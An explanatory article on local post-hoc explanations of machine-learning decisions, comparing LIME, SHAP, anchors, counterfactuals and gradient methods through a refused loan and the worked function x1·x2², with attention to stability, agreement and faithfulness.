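# Local post-hoc explanations of individual model decisions and their reliability

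## What is a local post-hoc explanation, and when is it reliable?

A local post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output for one input. A separate procedure computes it after training, usually because the model is too complicated to read. Lenders and hospitals use these explanations to justify a decision to the person it affects and to help staff review it. Developers use them to detect when a model has learned the wrong pattern. The best-known procedures, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017, and people have argued ever since about how far to trust their output.

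### One refused loan

Suppose a bank trains a model on records of past loans and how they turned out. The model can be treated as a function that takes a row of numbers and returns one number. Each number in the row is a feature, such as the applicant's savings or the duration of the loan. The number returned is the prediction, which here is the estimated probability that the borrower will default. The bank refuses any application whose probability is above a threshold.

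*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the case of an applicant called Alice, whom a model of this kind turns down. She wants to know what in her application put her predicted risk above the threshold. Telling her only that it was above the threshold would be true but wouldn't answer her question. Showing her the full calculation wouldn't help either, because in a neural network it can involve millions of learned numbers, and no one could find the reason by reading them.

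In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons. Under the *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A reason can be as brief as "length of residence", without saying whether the residence was too short, and according to the comment, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that the bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but that lenders must still give accurate reasons.

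A local explanation accounts for a model's prediction for one input, such as a single applicant, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over all the inputs it is meant for. The two can differ. For example, credit history may count for most in the model's decisions overall but not in its decision about Alice, whose history is spotless and whose application is weak in some other way. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, notes that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa.

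Some models need no separate procedure to explain their decisions. A traditional credit scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up, so an applicant can see which points make up the total. A small decision tree is just as easy to follow. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) calls such models self-explaining because they produce the explanation along with the prediction, whereas a post-hoc method needs an additional operation afterwards. The distinction is a matter of degree. Ribeiro and colleagues observed in 2016 that nobody can take in even a linear model when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to the result. Post-hoc methods are attractive because a lender can keep whichever model predicts best and add the explanation later.

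*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes a local post-hoc method as one that takes a function f and a point x₀ and returns an explanation E(f, x₀). How f was obtained doesn't matter. Many methods also need a reference input or a sample of data to compare x₀ with, which the notation leaves out. Much of the trouble with explanations comes from this comparison.

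### Forms an explanation can take

The most common form is an attribution, a list with one number for each feature. Alice's might be: low savings +0.12, long loan duration +0.07, steady job −0.03. A positive number means the feature raised the predicted risk relative to a baseline, such as an average applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats this as one narrow problem within explanation: splitting a single prediction into a contribution from each feature.

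An explanation can also be a rule. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) extracted rules from a model trained on data from Lending Club, an online lender. One rule was that the model predicts "bad loan" when the FICO credit score is 649 or below. Each rule guarantees that, among inputs that satisfy it and are drawn from a stated distribution, the model returns the same prediction at least a set share of the time, 95% in the paper. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs that fall outside the rule's conditions, and readers can tell from the rule which inputs those are.

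A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input for which the model would have decided differently. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. The same refusal may have many counterfactuals, such as a higher income, a smaller loan, or a bit of both. The closest one is not always the most helpful, since some features are easier for a person to change than others.

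The remaining form is a trace through the model's internal parts. For a neural network, the trace might show that low savings and a long loan together activated one internal unit, whose output pushed the score over the threshold. Unlike the other forms, which need only the model's inputs and outputs, a trace requires access to the model's internals.

These forms answer different questions. The rule shows Alice what was enough to get her application refused, and the counterfactual shows what would have got it approved. The attribution divides responsibility for the decision among the inputs, and the trace locates the parts of the model that produced it. So a counterfactual about income and an attribution that ranks savings highest can both be right about the same refusal.

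All of these explanations describe the model, which may be wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust but has no bearing on whether the person deserves it. Similarly, the £45,000 counterfactual describes what the model returns for a different row of numbers. It doesn't show whether a pay rise would make the applicant a safer borrower.

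### Three meanings of "reliable"

SHAP's explanation of the decision on Alice's loan application ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. When someone reruns SHAP on the same model and application, the top three are her savings, checking account and credit history. The lists differ because SHAP uses random sampling to fill in the features it treats as absent, and the second run drew a different sample.

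Most people would call that unreliable, but the word can mean several things:

- *Stability* is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the method, alters the input slightly or retrains the model. This is what failed Alice.
- *Agreement* is how far two methods give the same explanation of the same prediction.
- *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, whether or not it looks plausible to people.

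A faithful explanation can look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME put the weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" was a strong predictor in the training data, where it occurred in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A list of religious words would have looked more sensible but misrepresented the classifier.

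None of the three properties guarantees another. A method that returns "income, savings, loan duration" for every applicant and every model is perfectly stable but unfaithful, because its output doesn't depend on the model. A second method that returns the same list would agree with it completely, and both would be unfaithful. Real methods can also share errors. LIME and SHAP both query the model on synthetic variations of the input, some of which describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. If the model behaves oddly on those inputs, both methods can pick up the oddity, and their agreement is no evidence about how the model treats real applicants.

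An explanation method can also be faithful without being stable. A program that picks at random from all the true counterfactuals for Alice would always be faithful but would seldom give the same answer twice. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argue that a test of explanations should not automatically prefer one that stays the same when the model changes. A retrained model may use different features, in which case the explanation should change.

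Faithful methods can also disagree. Shanklin and colleagues construct a refused applicant with four risk factors. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) add 4 to her risk score only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, rank the four factors by splitting a joint effect among the features that produce it. Another method ranks them by correcting each factor on its own and measuring how far the score falls.

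| Factor | Share of the score, by Shapley values | Fall in the score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries under the first ranking, and credit history and utilisation under the second. The two notices would share no reasons, even though every number in the table is correct. The Shapley column adds up to 9.5, the gap between this applicant and one with none of the four marks. The other column adds up to 13.5 because it counts the joint effect twice.

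The second ranking is the one that helps the applicant, because if the lender had her utilisation wrong, the Shapley notice would give her no reason to check it. But Shanklin and colleagues also describe a case where the second method fails. A penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one alone leaves the penalty in place, so the method credits neither factor with an effect, even though together they cause the penalty.

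Even an explanation with all three properties can be worthless. "The model computed this score from your application" is faithful and stable, and different methods could agree on it. Günther and colleagues argue that the usual criteria don't exclude such trivial explanations, and they ask that an explanation also narrow down what the model could be.

### Why there is seldom an answer key

Comparing each explanation with the correct one would settle such disputes, but in real applications, as Rawal and colleagues put it, there is no oracle to supply the correct one. This is so even though the bank owns the model and can run it on any input.

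Evaluating an explanation is difficult partly because evaluators must decide which truth to compare it with. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that are responsible for the outcome in the world from the features that influence the model's prediction. People often use the former for comparison because they know something about them. With images, for example, evaluators commonly reward plausibility by giving an explanation a good mark for highlighting the object in the picture, whether or not the model used that region.

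A model's own behaviour is harder to measure than it looks. Finding out what Alice's savings contributed would ideally mean removing them from her record, but most models do not accept a blank, so another value has to replace them. The resulting record may be unlike any in the training data, in which case the model's response is weak evidence of how it handles real applicants. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires an attribution to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the input, using only the kinds of intervention that the training covered. Researchers can avoid the problem by using synthetic data, where they control what removing a feature means, but a bank with real customers cannot.

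A deeper difficulty is that "importance" can mean two different things, even when the model is completely open. Take the linear model 0.7·x1 + 0.3·x2. Benchmarks often treat its coefficients as the right answer for every input, which ranks x1 first. But at the point (1, 10), the first term is 0.7 and the second is 3, so x2 contributed most of the output. The coefficients measure how fast the output would change with each feature, while the terms measure how much each feature contributed.

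The reasons given also depend on whom the applicant is compared with, and US credit rules allow more than one comparison. The CFPB comment describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a scorecard. The lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant scored 20 points for savings and 30 for credit history. If those who just passed averaged 35 and 50, her gaps are 15 and 20, and the main reason is credit history. If all applicants averaged 45 and 52, her gaps are 25 and 22, and the main reason is savings. Both notices would comply, and the main reason differs even though the scorecard is fully known.

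Sarpong and Commey conclude that which of two attribution methods is correct is usually an ill-posed question. That seems right, but it doesn't justify believing whatever a method returns. Once someone has specified what a list of features is supposed to mean, and what comparison it relies on, they can test the list against the model and may find it wrong. The vendor's one-size-fits-all list would fail under almost any interpretation.

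### An example to work by hand

The same difficulty appears in a function of two inputs whose formula we know exactly, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2². At the point (3, 1), its output is 3·1² = 3. The function involves no training data or random sampling, so neither could cause a strange result.

One could say that x1 matters more to that 3 because it is the larger number, or that x2 does because it is squared. It is worth choosing an answer and a reason for it before seeing the numbers the methods return.

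## How do methods that vary the input explain a prediction?

One way to explain a model whose inner workings nobody can interpret is to change its input and see how the output changes. LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations all do this, often running the model thousands of times. They differ in which changes they try and how they turn the results into an explanation.

### LIME: a linear model fitted nearby

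LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model around one input with a linear model small enough to read. The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016 has five steps:

1. Make random variations of the input. For a text, LIME deletes words. For an image, it greys out patches of similar pixels. For a row of numbers, it draws new values.
2. Run the model on every variation and record the predictions.
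3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original input, using the formula exp(−D²/width²).
4. Pick a handful of features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression to those features and report its coefficients.

The time needed to explain a prediction depends mostly on how fast the model runs. On a laptop in 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds with 5,000 variations of the input. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

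LIME can only find reasons that it can test by varying the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so greying out patches cannot reveal that the model relies on it.

### How near is "nearby"?

The running example, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2² at the point (3, 1), shows how much depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose LIME draws each feature independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on the point, with standard deviation σ. Leave out the distance weights for now. Write x1 = 3 + u and x2 = 1 + v, where u and v are the random changes. Then

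f = (3 + u)(1 + v)² = (3 + u)(1 + 2v + v²).

With many variations, each coefficient of the linear fit approaches the average effect of its feature. Raising u by 1 raises the output by (1 + v)², so the coefficient of x1 is the average of (1 + v)². This is 1 + σ², because v averages 0 and v² averages σ². For x2, u averages out and leaves 3(1 + 2v + v²). The 2v term has slope 2, and the v² term adds nothing to the slope of a straight line because it rises equally in both directions. The coefficient of x2 is therefore 3·2 = 6 for any σ.

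The coefficients of x1 and x2 are 1 + σ² and 6, so x1 has the larger coefficient once σ exceeds √5, about 2.24. The same algebra gives the share of the output's variance that the linear fit captures.

| σ | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 6 | 99% |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 63% |
| √5 | 6 | 6 | 31% |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 27% |

Each row gives the coefficients of the best-fitting linear model for that neighbourhood, so both rankings are correct. In a tiny neighbourhood, the coefficients describe how steeply the function rises at the point itself. In a wide one, they describe its average behaviour over a region where x2 is often negative and the function is far from linear. When the neighbourhood is wide enough to flip the ranking, the linear model misses more than two-thirds of the variance. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring the quality of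 the fit on the variations and showing it to the user. A LIME explanation should probably include at least this measure, since the coefficients alone don't show how good the fit is.

The distance weights make the neighbourhood smaller still. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) analyses LIME with Gaussian variations and weights exp(−D²/2ν²) of width ν. Multiplying a Gaussian by such a weight gives a narrower Gaussian, with variance σ²ν²/(σ² + ν²). With σ = 3 and ν = 3, this variance is 4.5, so the coefficient of x1 falls from 10 to 5.5 and x2 ranks first again. Readers therefore need both σ and ν to know which region an explanation describes.

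*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME recovers a linear model's coefficients if it draws many Gaussian variations and doesn't sort the features into bins. But the standard version for tables does use bins. It replaces "savings of £2,300" with something like "savings between £1,000 and £3,000", and the coefficient then compares being inside that range with being outside it. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the default width of the neighbourhood also grows with the square root of the number of features and is already well above 1 with ten of them. Moving one feature to another bin counts as a distance of 1, so the default neighbourhood is wide enough that rows differing from the applicant in several features still carry a good deal of weight.

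Making the width very small to fix this gives most variations almost no weight, so the fit rests on a few of them. *GLIME* (2023) proves a bound on how many samples are enough for a given precision, and the bound contains the factor e^(4/width²). This factor is about 55 at a width of 1 and about 8.9 million at a width of 0.5. The bound may be pessimistic, but smaller widths clearly need more samples, and too few samples make LIME's answer vary from run to run. A decision tree's output is also flat between splits, so in a small enough neighbourhood every coefficient is zero.

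### SHAP: sharing out the difference from a baseline

SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline prediction among the features. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) took the rule for this division from game theory, where the Shapley value splits a group's earnings among its members.

Let v(S) stand for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

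φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins the features in S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i. So one can also compute φᵢ by adding the features one at a time, noting how far the output moves when i arrives, and averaging over all orders.

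In the running example, the two features can be added in two orders. The baseline is (0, 0), so an absent feature has the value 0. If x1 is added first, the output stays at 0, since f(0, 0) = f(3, 0) = 0, and adding x2 then raises it to 3. If x2 is added first, it contributes 0 and x1 contributes 3. Each feature contributes 0 in one order and 3 in the other, so each gets the average, 1.5.

| Baseline | Both absent | Only x1 present | Only x2 present | Both present | Attributions (x1, x2) |
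|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | (3, 0) |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | (0, 3) |

The choice of baseline alone determines whether x1 gets all the credit, x2 does, or they share it equally. All three baselines have a prediction of 0 and all three lists add up to 3, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one. The lists differ because a feature whose value equals the baseline's has made no difference relative to that baseline. Someone who chose x2 because of the square, or x1 because 3 is the larger number, can find a baseline that supports that choice.

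Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties: they add up to the prediction, they give nothing to features missing from the input, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. People often cite this theorem as a reason to trust SHAP over its rivals, but it rules out other ways of dividing the prediction among features only once v is fixed. It doesn't determine which v to use, and all three rows of the table satisfy it.

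LIME and SHAP can rank features in opposite orders, even for a linear model. In the earlier example, the model is 0.7·x1 + 0.3·x2 and the input is (1, 10). LIME without bins returns the coefficients, 0.7 and 0.3. SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline, which gives 0.7 and 3 when the baseline is (0, 0).

### Choosing the background data

In practice, SHAP usually takes values for the absent features from a sample of rows, called background data, rather than from a single baseline. To compute v for "only savings present", SHAP keeps Alice's savings, copies every other feature from each background row in turn, runs the model, and averages the results. The final attributions equal the average of the attributions computed with each row as the baseline. In the running example, a background of (0, 0) and (0, 1) gives attributions of (2.25,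 0.75).

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends averaging over a distribution because this avoids the problematic choice of a single fixed baseline. Averaging does make the result less dependent on one odd reference, but someone still has to choose the sample. As with the credit scorecard, the main reasons can change with the comparison group. A sample of approved applicants most closely fits Alice's question.

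Hwang and colleagues also argue formally that the background is part of the quantity SHAP estimates. SHAP's official tutorials commonly use 100 background rows. If these are a random sample of the training data, the attributions approximate those based on the full training data. A common shortcut replaces the rows with a few K-means cluster centres. This makes the results more consistent between runs, but it changes the quantity being estimated, and Hwang and colleagues found that the attributions can then be far from those based on the full data.

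### Making SHAP affordable

The formula uses v for every set of features, and M features have 2^M sets. Ten features have 1,024 sets, which is manageable. With 100 background rows, one explanation takes about 102,400 runs of the model. Hwang and colleagues computed explanations on this scale for 9,000 borrowers, which took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Their German credit data has 16 features, which have 65,536 sets, and a limit of 1,024 sets covers fewer than 2% of them.

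KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, estimates all the Shapley values at once from a sample of sets. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs, with a 1 for each feature that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. The two differ in the weights. KernelSHAP gives a set of s features the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights and all the sets, the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fit to match the baseline prediction and the actual prediction. Among ten features, a set with one feature present gets 70 times the weight of a set with five, and so does a set with nine.

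LIME gives more weight to variations close to the original input. KernelSHAP gives variations that keep only one of the applicant's values as much weight as those that keep all but one. A SHAP explanation is therefore "local" in a weaker sense than a LIME explanation. It explains one prediction, but it can depend on how the model behaves on inputs far from the applicant's, including the baseline.

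Decision trees and sums of trees don't require sampling feature sets. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which goes down each tree once, tracking what proportion of all feature sets would reach each leaf. When a split uses a present feature, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch. When the feature is absent, it follows both branches, weighted by the share of the training data that went each way. The running time grows in proportion to T·L·D² for T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of D. With 100 trees of 32 leaves and depth 5, that is on the order of 80,000 steps, while 30 features have over a billion sets. TreeSHAP's values are exact in the sense that they have no sampling error, but they depend on an assumption about absent features, and a different assumption gives different exact values.

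Neural networks have no equally fast exact method, and SHAP can take too long to be practical. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, estimated that explaining a hospital mortality model's predictions for 137,778 patients would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 with LIME. They advise against both for such models. Explaining a single patient's prediction takes much less time.

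### When features are correlated

Filling in absent features with values from other people's rows can produce applicants who could not exist. The longest-running argument about SHAP is over whether this matters.

Suppose a model returns x1 and ignores x2, but x2 always equals x1 in the population. The two might be the same income taken from two databases. Both are expressed as differences from their average, so their average is 0. For an applicant with x1 = x2 = 1, the model returns 1, and the baseline prediction is 0. What should v be when only x2 is present?

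The *interventional* value function, also called marginal, fills in x1 from the background data regardless of the value of x2. The average of x1 is 0, so x2 alone gives 0. x2 adds nothing whether it is added first or second, and the attributions are (1, 0).

The *conditional* value function, also called observational, fills in x1 with values that occur together with the known x2. Anyone with x2 = 1 also has x1 = 1, so knowing x2 alone gives an output of 1. Whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets an attribution of ½, although the model never uses x2.

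A model that returns x2, or the average of x1 and x2, would give every real applicant the same prediction as this one. The conditional attributions are (½, ½) for all three models, while the interventional ones are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), respectively. So the dispute is over whether models that give every real applicant the same prediction can still work differently. A developer would say they can, because a typing error could later appear in one of the databases and make their predictions differ. A scientist who wants to know how income relates to default may not care which copy the model uses.

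Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. They call interventional values true to the model and conditional values true to the data. For example, they trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so it received no interventional credit. It did receive conditional credit, because it is correlated with the inputs, and the credit for the inputs shrank.

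For lending, they favour the interventional version. They trained a model to predict default on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of value, and reset up to ten features to the average in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That result was almost guaranteed, because their model was a logistic regression, in which resetting a feature to its average changes the log odds of default by exactly its interventional value. The underlying argument doesn't depend on the experiment, though. An applicant who changes a feature that the model ignores will get the same answer.

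For biology, Chen and colleagues favour conditional values. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model, a lasso, tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did. The researchers also found that a different regression, the elastic net, spread the credit by itself, so interventional values were adequate for that model. This suggests that the choice of model caused some of the problem.

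Each version has a practical drawback. Interventional values are easier to compute, but they rely on unrealistic inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the inputs for two correlated features, and some lie well outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate. Conditional values avoid this but require a second model of how the features depend on one another. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats both drawbacks as serious. It also describes an argument that giving credit to features the model doesn't use can expose proxies, such as postcodes that stand in for race when a lender never sees race itself. But conditional credit for race would only show that race is correlated with something the model uses, and Chen and colleagues concede that simply checking the correlations would show this too.

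Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and then, to make it computable, assumed that the features are independent. In practice, that assumption gives interventional values, so anyone who reads the definition and then runs KernelSHAP may mistake its output for conditional values.

Some researchers want to base explanations on cause rather than correlation. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a feature x1 that influences x2. Learning x2 changes what one expects x1 to be, so the conditional version gives x2 credit for an effect that began with x1. The interventional version misses the part of x1's effect that passes through x2. The paper's method, DAG-SHAP, divides the credit among the arrows of a causal diagram. Someone has to supply that diagram, and few lenders could draw one that everybody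 accepts.

### Anchors: a rule that holds the prediction in place

An attribution for one applicant doesn't show how far it applies to others. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced anchors in 2018, they criticised their earlier method, LIME, on this point. LIME correctly found that "not" counted in favour of a positive verdict in "This movie is not bad". The word has the opposite effect in "not good", but a reader of LIME's explanation might expect it to be positive there too. The anchor for the review is the rule "contains *not* and *bad*", which clearly doesn't apply to "not good".

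An anchor's *precision* is the share of inputs satisfying its rule that get the same prediction as the original input. Its *coverage* is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the method as a search for the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach a required precision with high probability. The definition includes a probability because the algorithm estimates precision from samples and could be wrong.

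Trying every rule would take too long, so the algorithm builds one up. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and tries adding each condition that the input meets. It keeps the condition with the highest estimated precision, and repeats until the rule is precise enough. At each step it uses most of its model runs on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out that, for text, the default software looks for the shortest rule instead of measuring coverage, because short rules tend to cover more.

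Anchors explain decisions, so in the running example we call the output "high" if it is at least 2. We assume that both features independently take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability. The condition x1 = 3 keeps the output high for three of the four values of x2, a precision of 75%. The condition x2 = 1 keeps it high for two of the four values of x1, a precision of 50%. The algorithm picks x1 = 3 first, then adds x2 = 1 because 75% is below the required 95%. The resulting anchor, "x1 = 3 and x2 = 1", covers one input in sixteen.

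Now suppose that x2 is never 0. The condition x1 = 3 alone then has a precision of 100% and covers a quarter of all inputs, so x2 drops out of the explanation even though the function is the same. An anchor depends on the distribution of variations much as SHAP depends on its background data. With images, this distribution can be very odd. To explain why a network classified a photograph as a beagle, Ribeiro and colleagues kept some patches of the photograph and covered the rest with other pictures, producing beagles under water and beagles with human bodies. A precision of 95% on such inputs is weak evidence of the anchor's precision on photographs that people take.

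Anchors can still show patterns that would be hard to see in a list of weights. One rule from a model of reoffending predicted re-arrest for men who were black and unmarried, with one to five earlier convictions and a current crime not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions. However, a rule doesn't rank its conditions by importance or show what would happen if one of them no longer held. As Günther and colleagues note, there may also be several valid anchors for the same input, so the absence of a feature from one of them doesn't show that the model ignored it.

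### Counterfactuals: the nearest different decision

Counterfactual explanations do deal with what would have to change. Wachter and colleagues find them by keeping the model f fixed and searching for an input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the applicant's actual record and y′ is the output she wants. The first term penalises missing that output, and d(x, x′) penalises moving away from her record. In practice, the search starts with a small λ, which gives the first term little weight, and raises it until the output for x′ is close enough to y′. Searches from different starting points can end at different counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues suggest giving the applicant several of them.

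The choice of distance d strongly affects which counterfactual is found. Their suggested default divides the absolute change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data (its median absolute deviation), then adds up the results. Adding up absolute changes tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to read.

Suppose the decision in the running example changes when the output falls to 0.75. Either changing x2 alone from 1 to 0.5 or changing x1 alone from 3 to 0.75 would do this. If both features vary equally in the data, the distances are 0.5 for x2 and 2.25 for x1, so the closest counterfactual changes x2. If x1 typically varies five times as much as x2, its distance drops to 0.45 and the closest counterfactual changes x1 instead, so the advice depends on the spread of other people's data.

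Wachter and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, LSAT entrance exam score, and race. For each student, they looked for a counterfactual with an average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distance and race restricted to its two actual values, one student's counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6, because grades span a narrow range and even a large change in them adds little to the distance. With the suggested distance, her grade average stayed at 3.7 and only her exam score changed, from 48 to 32.4. The counterfactuals also changed the race of every black student to white and never the reverse, which showed that the model depended on race without anyone having to inspect its internals.

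A counterfactual doesn't show why the model's decision boundary is where it is, or whether a person could make the change. In one of Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals for a model of diabetes risk, a patient would score 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level were 154.3, but the counterfactual doesn't show how she could reach that level.

The search also treats features as though each could change without affecting the others. Wachter and colleagues defend this because accurate causal models are hard to build, and because people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes. The defence works well when someone is correcting a mistake. If the bank has recorded Alice's income as £30,000 instead of £45,000, correcting the figure changes nothing else in her file, so the counterfactual describes exactly the record that the model will receive next. But if she raises her income by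 moving to a new job, her length of employment resets to zero, and the model will receive a different record from the one in the explanation.

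## How do methods that use the model's gradients explain a prediction?

LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by running the model on many altered inputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, so a program can instead work backwards through the chain and compute, in one pass, how fast the output would change with each input feature. Explanation methods reuse this procedure, called backpropagation, from training software, which uses it to adjust a network's weights.

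### The slope at the input

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each feature. Each slope is how fast the output rises as that feature rises and the others stay fixed. For the running example, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2², the slope in x1 is x2² and the slope in x2 is 2·x1·x2, so the gradient at (3, 1) is (1, 6). Raising x2 from 1 to 1.01 raises the output by about 0.06, six times the change in x2.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to explain image classifiers. For very small changes to a given picture, the network's score for a class is approximately linear in the pixel values, and the gradient gives the coefficients. They made a map of the picture by taking the largest absolute gradient value across each pixel's colour channels. The map is brightest where a small change would move the score most. Computing the whole map takes one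 backward pass, while estimating the same gradient by changing one input value at a time would take about 150,000 runs of the network for a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture.

A feature's slope is different from its contribution to the prediction, though. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a network on simulated data where the outcome was X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 plus noise. The gradients for X1, X2 and X4 were close to 1 whatever values the features had. Slopes also depend on units. The slope for savings measured in pounds is a thousandth of the slope for savings measured in thousands of pounds, so ranking features by gradient means little unless they share a scale.

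*Gradient times input* multiplies each slope by the feature's value. For the linear model 0.7·x1 + 0.3·x2 at (1, 10), it gives 0.7 and 3, which are the two terms of the sum. In the running example it gives (3, 6), which adds up to 9, but the output is 3. The method assumes the slope at (3, 1) holds all the way back to zero, but f is much flatter near zero.

When the gradient is multiplied by the feature's value, a feature whose value is 0 always gets an attribution of 0. Smilkov et al. (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the map can never highlight the ball. Similarly, an applicant with no missed payments would get no credit for her clean record, even if it was the main reason for her approval. Shrikumar et al. (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*,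 point out that the method implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros. Developers often rescale features so that their average is 0, and the same formula then compares the applicant with an average one. This routine step can therefore change what the explanation means without anyone having chosen a baseline.

### When the slope is flat

Gradients can miss a feature's importance when its effect has saturated, meaning that small changes to the feature no longer affect the prediction. Suppose a model lowers an applicant's predicted risk for each pound of savings up to £10,000 and ignores anything above that. An applicant with £20,000 gets the full reduction, but the gradient at £20,000 is zero, so a gradient-based explanation would show her savings as unimportant.

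*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the one-unit network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show that gradients can miss an input's effect. ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, both the gradient and gradient times input are 0, although increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

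Changing features one at a time doesn't solve this. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output depends on i1 + i2 but levels off once the sum reaches 1. If both inputs are 1, resetting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The penalty that applies when either of two risk factors is bad works the same way.

Slopes can also jump, as in a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), where the slope is 0 below x = 10 and 1 above it. At x = 9.99, gradient times input gives x an attribution of 0. At 10.01 the attribution is 10.01, although the output is only 0.01. In a network that detected short patterns in DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues found that the importance gradient times input gave to a pattern rose suddenly once the match reached a certain strength, and then differed little between good matches and better ones.

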